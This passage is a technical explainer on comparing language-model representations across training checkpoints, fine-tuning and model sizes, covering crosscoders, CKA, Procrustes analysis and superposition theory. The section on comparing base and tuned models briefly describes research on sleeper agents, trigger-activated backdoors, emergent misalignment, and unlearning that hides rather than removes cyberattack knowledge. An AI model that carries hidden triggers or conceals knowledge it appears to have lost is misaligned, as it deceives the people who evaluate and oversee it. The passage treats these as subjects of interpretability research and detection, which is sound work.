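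The ratio ignores sign, so a feature that helps agreement at one checkpoint and harms it equally at another gets shares of 0.5 and 0.5. It also tends to give later checkpoints larger shares if the model becomes more confident, because every effect on its verb preference may then grow. Dividing each effect by the model's total preference for the right verb at that checkpoint would correct for this, provided the preference is clearly above zero. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by ablating features. The shift towards word classes is convincing as a pattern in the features Bayazit and colleagues examined, but it rests on hand-written descriptions of the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, and they acknowledge that their descriptions are partly subjective.

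In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features also came to respond to more languages during training. At 6 billion tokens, many grammatical features responded to only one language. By 341 billion tokens, the languages in Latin script shared more of their ten most important features for number agreement than at 55 billion, although accuracy had barely changed. Between 6 and 55 billion tokens, however, the overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had fallen slightly. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, apart from those for punctuation and brackets.

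### Misaligned and split features

A crosscoder can misalign features by combining unrelated concepts from different checkpoints into one feature. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because a feature that fires for the wrong concept worsens the reconstruction. Their features were also consistent enough to describe. But combining concepts that usually occur together would cause little error, so a crosscoder might combine an early feature for the word "these" with a later one for plural nouns.

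Reading the passages that activate a feature won't reliably reveal this, because the feature's activation strength is computed from all checkpoints together. A better check is to train a difference-of-means probe for the concept at each checkpoint and compare its direction with the feature's direction at that checkpoint.

The shared strengths can also make a concept look present too early. Information that "keys" is plural may come entirely from a later checkpoint, and the early decoder will then add whatever the early plurals happen to have in common. Suppose an early model gives every noun form its own perpendicular direction of length 1, with nothing that plurals share. The average of n plurals still differs from the average of their n singulars by a vector of length

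√(2/n)

which is the early decoder norm that gives the best reconstruction, ignoring the penalty. For 1,000 nouns it is 0.04, but for two nouns it is 1. A long decoder vector is therefore weak evidence of a general concept when the feature fires on only a few words.

Splitting is the opposite error, in which one concept gets several features, each covering a different period of training. Ge and colleagues found three features that all fire on long repeated passages, each existing for one stretch of training before another abruptly replaced it. At nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, only one feature represented this concept, but larger dictionaries produced more of these features across training as a whole. They saw splitting mostly in features that fire very often, and suggest that the activation patterns of these features may change slightly as training refines them.

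Splitting could explain some of the stranger results from Pythia-1B. One feature for the fragment "man" has relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it seems to stop mattering for agreement at 4 billion tokens and then matter again. Another feature may have represented "man" at that point.

To follow the plural through training with these checks, we would:

1. Scale the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length, then train crosscoders on ordinary text with several dictionary sizes and random seeds.
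2. Rank the features by the difference between their average strengths on plural and singular training nouns. Since the strengths are shared, one ranking covers all checkpoints.
3. Plot each leading feature's decoder norm, and the cosine between its direction at each checkpoint and its final direction.
4. Whenever a feature appears or disappears, look for another feature with a similar direction at a neighbouring checkpoint. Ge and colleagues used a cosine above 0.7. If the two respond to the same nouns, treat them as one feature.
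5. Train a new probe at each checkpoint and test it on unseen nouns. If it succeeds where the feature's norm is near zero, the crosscoder has missed something.
6. Ablate the feature at each checkpoint and measure verb agreement.

The crosscoder's reconstruction also needs checking at each checkpoint. In Bayazit and colleagues' experiments, replacing the activations with reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the increase was about 0.35 and more features were dead.

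### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Instead of checkpoints, crosscoders can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, such as a chat assistant. A feature with similar decoder norms in both models is shared, and one with a norm near zero in the base model appears to be new.

The form of the sparsity penalty affects how many features look new. According to an explanation of the method in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, adding up the norms from the two models encourages features exclusive to one of them. Suppose each model encodes the plural with a decoder vector of length 1. One shared feature adds λ(1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss, and two exclusive features also add λ + λ = 2λ, so the penalty doesn't favor sharing. If the penalty used the length of the two decoder vectors joined end to end, the shared feature would add only √2 λ.

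The penalty can also hide a feature that is weakly present in the base model. When the feature's strength is fixed at 1, the penalty shortens each decoder norm by λ/2 and sets any norm of λ/2 or less to zero, just as it shrinks feature strengths in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. With λ = 0.2, a feature of length 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model gets norms of 0 and 0.9, so tuning appears to have created it.

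*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that such misattribution was a serious problem when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The paper checks for it with Latent Scaling, which measures more accurately how strongly each feature is present in each model. Replacing the usual penalty with BatchTopK greatly reduced the problem. The remaining chat-specific features included one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

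Another difficulty is that fine-tuning changes both the model and the text it typically processes. Stage-wise model diffing, another method from the Transformer Circuits Thread, is meant to separate the two effects. It takes a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and trains one copy further on the new text and another on the tuned model. If a feature's direction changes only with the new model, the new text alone can't explain the change. The method found relevant features in sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt.

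Anthropic reports that even a well-built comparison of two models can turn up thousands of features unique to one of them, far more than anyone can study closely, and that only a small fraction may matter for safety. It uses the method to screen for promising features, then tests those separately. In two Chinese models, one feature that passed these tests controls pro-government censorship and propaganda.

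Researchers can compare neurons across checkpoints without a dictionary. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the tuned model usually has an obvious counterpart in the base model. Shone and Dunlap compared these pairs in models deliberately given a flaw. Some had backdoors, which cause bad behaviour in response to a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

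Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons learned in pretraining. If this holds more widely, a tuned model's new behaviour may come mainly from old functions operating in new situations. A search limited to features that exist only in the tuned model would then miss much of what changed.

They also examined unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in models trained to forget material relevant to cyberattacks. The models scored lower on questions about this material, but most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

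## Comparing models of different sizes

For each token, Pythia-70M computes 512 numbers at every layer and Pythia-6.9B computes 4,096. The 37th number in one model has no counterpart in the other. Models of equal width have the same problem. BERT models that started from different random weights encoded the same properties in almost unrelated subspaces. We therefore can't measure the angle between a plural direction in a small model and one in a large model. Researchers instead fit a map between the two spaces, compare how each model arranges the same examples, run the same probe in every model, or pair neurons that respond alike.

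### Rotating one space onto another

Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that brings two sets of activations closest together. We put the two models' activations for the same inputs in the rows of X and Y, subtract each model's average, scale both sets to the same overall size, and pad the narrower one with columns of zeros. The method then finds the rotation W (reflections count too) that minimises

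‖XW − Y‖

The solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. The mismatch that remains is the Procrustes distance.

A rotation leaves every distance and angle between examples unchanged, so a close fit means both models arrange the inputs in nearly the same way. A poor fit is harder to interpret, as with the jump at 410 million parameters in Sawmya and colleagues' study. If both models have a plural direction but the larger one stretches it to twice the length relative to everything else, no rotation can remove the difference.

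A general linear map can stretch a representation as well as rotate it, but this flexibility may let it fit even unrelated representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can't tell representations apart once their width reaches the number of examples, unless some examples are redundant. Our 200 test nouns have 400 forms, fewer than the 512 numbers in a Pythia-70M activation, so a linear map could take their activations exactly onto 400 random vectors. Fitting the map on the training nouns and scoring it on the test nouns avoids this problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that a claim of convergence has no definite meaning unless we specify which maps count as leaving a representation unchanged.

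### Comparing similarity matrices

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, needs no map. We subtract each model's average activation and take the dot product of every pair of examples. For n examples this gives an n × n matrix, whatever the model's width. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine between the two matrices when we treat each as one long list of numbers:

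CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here are three small models of different widths, with averages already at zero:

| Noun form | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0, −2) | (−1) |
| keys | (1, −1) | (−1, 0, 2) | (−1) |
| dog | (−1, 1) | (1, 0, −2) | (1) |
| dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (1) |

The dot products of "key" with the four forms are 2, 0, 0, −2 in model A and 5, −3, 3, −5 in model B. The other rows contain the same values in a different order. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 4 × (10 + 10) = 80, and the sums of squares are 32 for A and 272 for B. The CKA of A and B is therefore 80/√(32 × 272), or 0.86. Both models encode the noun and its number, but B gives number more weight.

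Model C gives "key" and "keys" the same activation, so it doesn't represent number at all. Its CKA with model A is still 16/√(32 × 16), or 0.71, because both models distinguish the nouns from one another in the same way. Rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does, so the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, since networks trained from different random weights tend to share their largest components. But when a concept accounts for little of the variance, two models can score high even if one of them doesn't represent it.

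Comparing only a concept's centroids helps with the days of the week. It fails for grammatical number, which has just two centroids, singular and plural. Any two distinct centroids lie on a line, so the CKA between models is always 1.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) applies a similar matrix comparison to a single domain, emotion. It reports a correlation of 0.919 between the emotion matrices of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the highest for any two instruction-tuned models in the study. The paper concludes that a model's family can matter more than its size. But Meta made the 3B model partly by pruning the 8B one, which may explain much of the match.

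Width also inflates CKA. For two unrelated sets of noise with equal variance in every direction, the expected value is about

d / (n + d)

where d is the width. With 400 noun forms, that is 0.56 at a width of 512 and 0.91 at 4,096. Real activations have most of their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still favours wide models. Hu and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for it.

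### The same probe in every model

Running the same experiment separately in each model avoids having to match their spaces. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect each property from at most k neurons in a layer, and reduced k from 256 to 1. If a probe can detect a property from one neuron in a large model but needs many in a small one, the property is more concentrated in the large model.

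This happened on average, but not for every property. Some, including certain facts about people, gained a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Parts of speech and compound words changed little, and a few simple properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues also describe splitting, where a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

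Splitting can make a richer representation score worse. Suppose a small model has one neuron for all plurals, and a large model has one for people and one for objects. If each covers half the plurals and nothing else, a single-neuron probe has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is

2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The score returns to 1 with two neurons. Superposition can produce the same pattern, but it makes several neurons fire together on the same noun, while only one fires after a split.

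Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. A single neuron can therefore remain a good detector of French while contributing much less to the model's performance on French text.

Gurnee and colleagues reported results from each model's best layer. This somewhat favours Pythia-6.9B because it has 32 layers, compared with six in Pythia-70M, and eight times as many neurons per layer.

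### Neurons that recur across models

Another way to compare models is to find neurons that fire on the same text. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran pairs of similar-sized models on about 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was the other's best match, and they call these Rosetta Neurons.

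Models with different tokenizers can't always be compared token by token, because they may split the same word differently. If one splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired" and the other into "un" and "desired", the only boundaries they share are the start and end of the word. Dravid and colleagues therefore average each neuron's activations over the whole word and correlate the averages.

Across pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, the number of recurring neurons followed a power law:

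recurring neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With α = 0.6, the number of recurring neurons grows about 10-fold (50^0.6) over that range, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was.

Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, only 20 to 100 matches remained. Having more neurons to choose from therefore doesn't explain the growth. However, the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matched neurons may be only weakly correlated.

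Larger models in different families have often processed different amounts of text. To separate the effect of size from that of training, Dravid and colleagues matched pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. They did this at the same training steps for every size, so all sizes had processed the same number of tokens.

| Model | Neurons | Matches at step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 25,000 | Step 143,000 |
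|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 513 | 517 |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 704 | 784 | 778 |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,394 | 1,535 |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,186 | 3,156 |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,154 | 5,178 |
| Exponent α | | 0.14 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

From step 25,000 on, the counts barely changed with further training but still rose with size. By the end, the share of neurons with a match was 17 percent in the smallest model and 5 percent in the largest. This is good evidence that size has an effect of its own, although the controlled comparison stops at 410 million parameters. The choice of checkpoint also matters, because the exponent was above 1 at step 1,000, and comparing the models there would have led to the conclusion that larger models share a growing proportion of their neurons.

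In larger models, the recurring neurons were also more selective and fired more often on code and mathematics. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of superposition.

For grammatical number, matching neurons misses a plural direction that is spread over many neurons. It also can't reveal splitting, because each neuron has at most one partner.

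### How many neurons a prediction needs

The November 2026 study by inneratom-ai extended Tigges and colleagues' test, which silences all but the most active neurons, to 23 open models. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons per token that kept the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. That share was 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters, and 21.5 percent in the largest, which has 27 billion.

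The number of neurons nevertheless rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The totals follow from the shares:

- 270M: 14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons
- 27B: 286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1,330,000 neurons

The total grew 36-fold while the share fell to 0.57 of its earlier value, so their product grew about 20.5-fold (36 × 0.57). The other three dense families (those without separate experts) show the same pattern over narrower size ranges.

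| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

People who think neurons are readable can cite the falling share, because a smaller fraction of a larger model's neurons contributes to any one prediction. Sceptics can cite the number of neurons involved, because explaining a prediction in the largest Gemma model would mean accounting for about 20 times as many. Neither figure shows whether a neuron has one meaning.

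Part of the falling share may come from neurons that the model hardly uses. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found that more than 70 percent of the neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model never fired on a large and varied collection of text.

The fixed percentage is also a stricter standard for better models. A 2.9 percent rise in loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. With a fixed absolute rise, the number of neurons would probably grow more slowly. To study one concept, we could instead find each model's smallest agreement circuit that reaches a faithfulness of 0.9, and report its size and its share of all neurons.

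### Do larger models converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that models converge on the same representation as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. Part of the evidence is that more capable language and vision models represent captions and their matching pictures more similarly. If larger models all converged this way, the growth of a concept's representation with model size would have a predictable end point.

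*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that size alone can produce higher similarity scores in larger models. Wider models score higher by chance on CKA and similar measures. Deeper models also score higher by chance when studies report the best match among all pairs of layers, as they often do, because there are more pairs to choose from. The number of pairs rises from 36 for two six-layer models to 1,024 for two 32-layer models.

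Their correction shuffles which caption belongs to which picture, with the same shuffle at every layer, and finds the best match again. After a few hundred shuffles, the 95th percentile of the scores gives a threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap, the average share of an example's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, at any width. They conclude that models converge on which examples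 are close together, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the examples with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability. The trend flattened for both trees and neighbours when the lengths of the shared links also had to agree closely.

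The distinction between relations and distances is convincing, but the tree captures less global structure than it seems to. It links each example to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. That may be why the two overlaps had a correlation of 0.968 across model pairs.

The number of candidate neighbours in the test set also affects measured similarity. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that as this number grew, neighbour overlap fell by a factor of up to 50 between text and image models, but by at most a factor of two between models of the same kind. With few candidates, two models can agree just by putting animals near animals. The result casts more doubt on convergence between text and image models than on similarity among language models.

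Similarity between language models' representations seems more closely related to capability than to size. Hu and colleagues compared how context moves words in Qwen2.5-32B with how it moves them in other models. Similarity measured by CKA correlated at 0.779 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only at 0.314 with the number of parameters, which was not significant. A comparison of subspaces gave correlations of 0.808 and 0.665, both significant, so the contrast depends partly on the measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could explain both capability and similarity.

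Two papers tested a more practical form of similarity, using linear maps with a constant offset. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used such a map to steer a large model with vectors found in a small one. If a mapped vector steers the larger model on new prompts, the map has captured something that model's later layers respond to, which a similarity score can't show. Both papers used only models from one family with a shared tokenizer, so they don't show that all large models converge.

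### A fair test for one concept

To find out whether size changes the representation of grammatical number, we would compare models that differ in as little else as possible.

| Hold constant | In the noun experiment |
|---|---|
| Training data | Pythia models, which all learned from the same mixture of text |
| Tokens | The same training step at every size |
| Tokenizer | One vocabulary, in which both forms of every noun are single tokens |
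| Probe power | The same nouns and settings, with every activation reduced to 512 numbers |
| Relative depth | Layers at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through; halfway is layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-70M and layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B |

Training data and token count are the first things to consider because they change representations even when the architecture stays the same. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. The CKA between them rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while scores for shuffled pairs stayed near zero.

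Reducing every activation to 512 dimensions ensures that a probe on a wide model has no more weights to fit than a probe on a narrow one. A random projection does this without using the labels, but it can obscure a weak signal. The results should therefore also include the full-width score and the score on random labels.

Each size also needs its own baseline. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), the similarity between a Serbian sentence in Latin script and the same sentence in Cyrillic was 0.50 in the 270-million-parameter Gemma model and 0.65 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The baseline, the similarity between unrelated sentences, fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The gap therefore grew from 0.08 to 0.44, far more than the 0.15 rise in similarity for matching sentences. For the nouns, an untrained copy of each model provides a baseline.

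If two models look similar, we can check whether grammatical number contributes to the similarity. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) examines which linguistic properties account for agreement between models. It compares one model's arrangement of intact sentences with the dissimilarities between intact and altered sentences in another model. To test grammatical number, we would alter the sentences by swapping singular and plural.

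A larger model usually reaches a lower loss than a smaller one trained on the same text, so we can also compare them at equal loss, using an earlier checkpoint of the larger model. If the two models then represent grammatical number equally well, the larger one may simply have learned it sooner. If their representations still differ in how many dimensions they have or which kinds of noun and sentence they cover, faster learning alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

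## Explanations of why representations expand

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for why representations expand. The first is that a network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones because the broad ones are stronger patterns in its training data. The second is that a wider network can hold more features with less interference between them. The third is that single neurons start with a narrow function and then take on related ones.

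### Broad distinctions first

A network without nonlinear functions is simple enough for exact mathematics. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed one with a single hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to predict the item's properties. Here is a small training set of this kind:

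| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns and gives each a strength. The strongest pattern (2.65) is what all four items have in common. The distinction between animals and plants is next (1.73), followed by those between canary and salmon and between oak and rose (1 each). The animal–plant distinction is stronger than the last two because it involves all four items and two shared properties.

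Let s be a distinction's strength in the data and a the strength the network has learned so far. The network stores a as the product of two weights, one per layer. If both weights are equal, each is √a. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, multiplied by the other weight. The product therefore grows as

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where one unit of time is 1/(Pλ) passes through P training examples at learning rate λ. Growth is slow at first, however large the error, because each weight's change is multiplied by another weight that is still tiny. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

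a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the starting value. To find when the network has learned half of the distinction, we set a(t) to s/2. This gives e^(2st) = s/a₀ − 1, so

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

With a₀ = 0.001, a distinction of strength 4 is half learned at t = ln(3,999)/8 ≈ 1.04, and one of strength 2 at t = ln(1,999)/4 ≈ 1.90. If "plant or animal" has strength 4 and "bird or fish" has strength 2, then at t = 1.4 the network has learned 95 percent of the first distinction and 12 percent of the second, so it represents the canary as an animal but barely distinguishes it from the salmon.

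This order depends on the network having two layers. In a network with a single weight matrix, a distinction of strength s that starts near zero follows s(1 − e^(−t)), so it is half learned at about t = 0.69 whatever its strength.

In the theory, an item's position in the hidden layer along the axis for a distinction is proportional to √a, so the representation gains a dimension as the network learns each distinction. By our calculation, the effective rank for the two distinctions above starts at 2, when both are equally tiny, falls to 1.25 at t = 1.4, and ends at 1.89. Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse and expansion in language models. The theory does not produce the later compression they found, because its learned distinctions never weaken.

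However, a network's prediction that an item has a property can rise and then fall. In the table, the prediction that a salmon flies is a sum of contributions from the patterns: 0.25 from what all items share, 0.25 from being an animal, and −0.5 from the difference between salmon and canary. A network that has learned the first two patterns but not the third gives "the salmon flies" a value of 0.5, which drops to 0 as it learns the third. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, like the belief that worms have bones.

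A category that is too small or too noisy never forms. For K₀ items that share K_f features, among N₀ items and N_f features in all, the condition for learning is

SNR × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f) > 1

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is how often the features occur within the category and q is how often they occur elsewhere. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, the network learns a category of 40 items and 40 features (1.26) but not one of 30 items and 30 features (0.71).

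Broad distinctions are not always the strongest. Saxe and colleagues show that if birds and fish differ enough from each other, the distinction between them can become stronger than the one between animals and plants, and the network then learns it first. To predict the order in which a language model learns distinctions, we would have to measure how strong each one is in the training text, because counting the nouns each category covers is not enough.

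The linear model leaves out most of what distinguishes a transformer, including attention and nonlinear functions. It also assumes tiny starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs, whereas words in real text are strongly correlated. A linear hidden layer can't preserve more independent distinctions than it has dimensions, so the model can't explain superposition. Its solution determines the hidden representation only up to a rotation, so it doesn't determine which neurons carry which distinctions. The order in which distinctions are learned doesn't seem to depend on linearity. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which Saxe and colleagues reproduce, separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

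### More room in wider models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced a small network for studying how features share dimensions. It compresses n feature values x into m numbers and tries to recover them:

h = Wᵀx, y = max(0, Wh + b)

Each row of W is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average squared error ‖y − x‖².

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this model to study why language models improve as they get larger. They sampled data in which most feature values were zero and some features were more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition by penalising or encouraging long rows in W.

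With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and ignored the rest. Its loss then depended on how often the ignored features occurred. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1).

With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlap between directions. Geometry limits how small that overlap can be. Among ν vectors of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

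√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For three arrows in a plane, this gives 0.5, exactly the overlap of arrows 120 degrees apart. For one vector per token in Pythia's vocabulary of 50,304, it gives 0.044 at a width of 512 and 0.015 at 4,096. Interference enters the loss as the squared overlap, which falls about 8.6-fold as the width grows 8-fold. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the squared overlap is close to 1/m. The loss in Liu and colleagues' toy model also fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, and faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

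To compare this with real models, they treated tokens as features and examined the vectors that models use to score the vocabulary. In the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, the average squared overlap of these vectors also fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with

L = C/m^k + constant

where the constant depends on the model family and the test text. The exponent k was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. With k = 0.91, doubling the width reduces the part of the loss that depends on size to 53 percent of its former value, compared with 50 percent for k = 1.

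A matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism, because other mechanisms can produce the same one. The toy model gives an exponent of 1 without strong superposition if α = 2. Liu and colleagues mention another theory in which parameters do the same task independently, with noise, so a wider network averages the noise away and its loss also falls as 1/m. They argue that this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. The observed exponent is a little over two error margins below 1. The vectors they examined are also for output tokens, and may behave differently from the features inside the model.

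Depth is the biggest complication, because larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses due to width and depth fall at similar rates when a model is well proportioned, but they don't know how loss depends on depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 combinations of depth and width, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. At a fixed number of parameters, a wider model must have fewer layers. They found that the best depth grew as the 0.46th power of the parameter count. By that fit, a model with 100 times the parameters should have about 8 times the depth and 3.5 times the width. A stronger test of the superposition account would vary width while keeping depth and training data fixed, and measure both the loss and the overlap of internal features.

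### From some features to all of them

The simple version of this account assumes that a network with strong superposition gives every feature a direction. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) tests that assumption in the same toy model, with 10,000 equally common features and an average of 50 active at a time.

In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were equally common. As the width grew, more features gained a direction of substantial length, until at a critical width every feature had one. Superposition occurred on both sides of this transition, since even the narrowest networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

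The transition comes from a trade-off. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width, but storing it adds interference, which shrinks as the network gets wider. With n features and an average of E active, the critical width is roughly

m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

multiplied by a constant of order one. For this experiment the formula gives 50 × ln(200), or about 265. Below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on width and is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Above it, the loss falls as 1/m, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it.

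When some features are more common than others, the common ones tend to get directions first, and the network must be wider to store every feature. The theory therefore predicts that extra width first adds directions for rarer features. A rare plural like "octopi" may have no direction of its own in a narrow model and gain one in a wider model. Once every feature has a direction, extra width makes the existing directions easier to read. Nobody has yet located the transition between these two kinds of growth in a language model, where neither n nor E is known.

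### Neurons that grow offshoots

According to the superposition account, a network can combine unrelated concepts if they rarely occur together. Cammarata argues that neurons mostly combine related concepts, through a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing, then things related to it, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

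Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Much of its evidence comes from image models, starting with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a sharp V shape, because fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate it, while round shapes suppress it.

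Cammarata has also withdrawn his interpretation of the circuit that first introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons, and he and Chris Olah thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

The last layer of InceptionV1 is still hard to read, which he attributes to its architecture. When he used a later, improved design with the same training data and model size, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for specific kinds. DeepTech深科技 describes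 a related experiment that cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons that had detected curves at particular angles were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings.

The 10-neuron result is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears. Superposition is useful only when few features are active at a time, and most images contain some kind of curve. If a layer has ten neurons for such common, closely related features, merging the features would probably work best, and the superposition account doesn't predict random mixtures in that case. Shrinking a late layer would be a better test, because its features are rarer and less alike.

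Earlier research on image models is more mixed. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people could understand nine models and concluded that larger scale alone didn't help. That is compatible with Cammarata's view that architecture explains the improvement, but it doesn't support the idea that extra room makes neurons clearer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders can split some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons into clearer features. This doesn't settle the matter, because an autoencoder could also split a neuron with several related offshoots.

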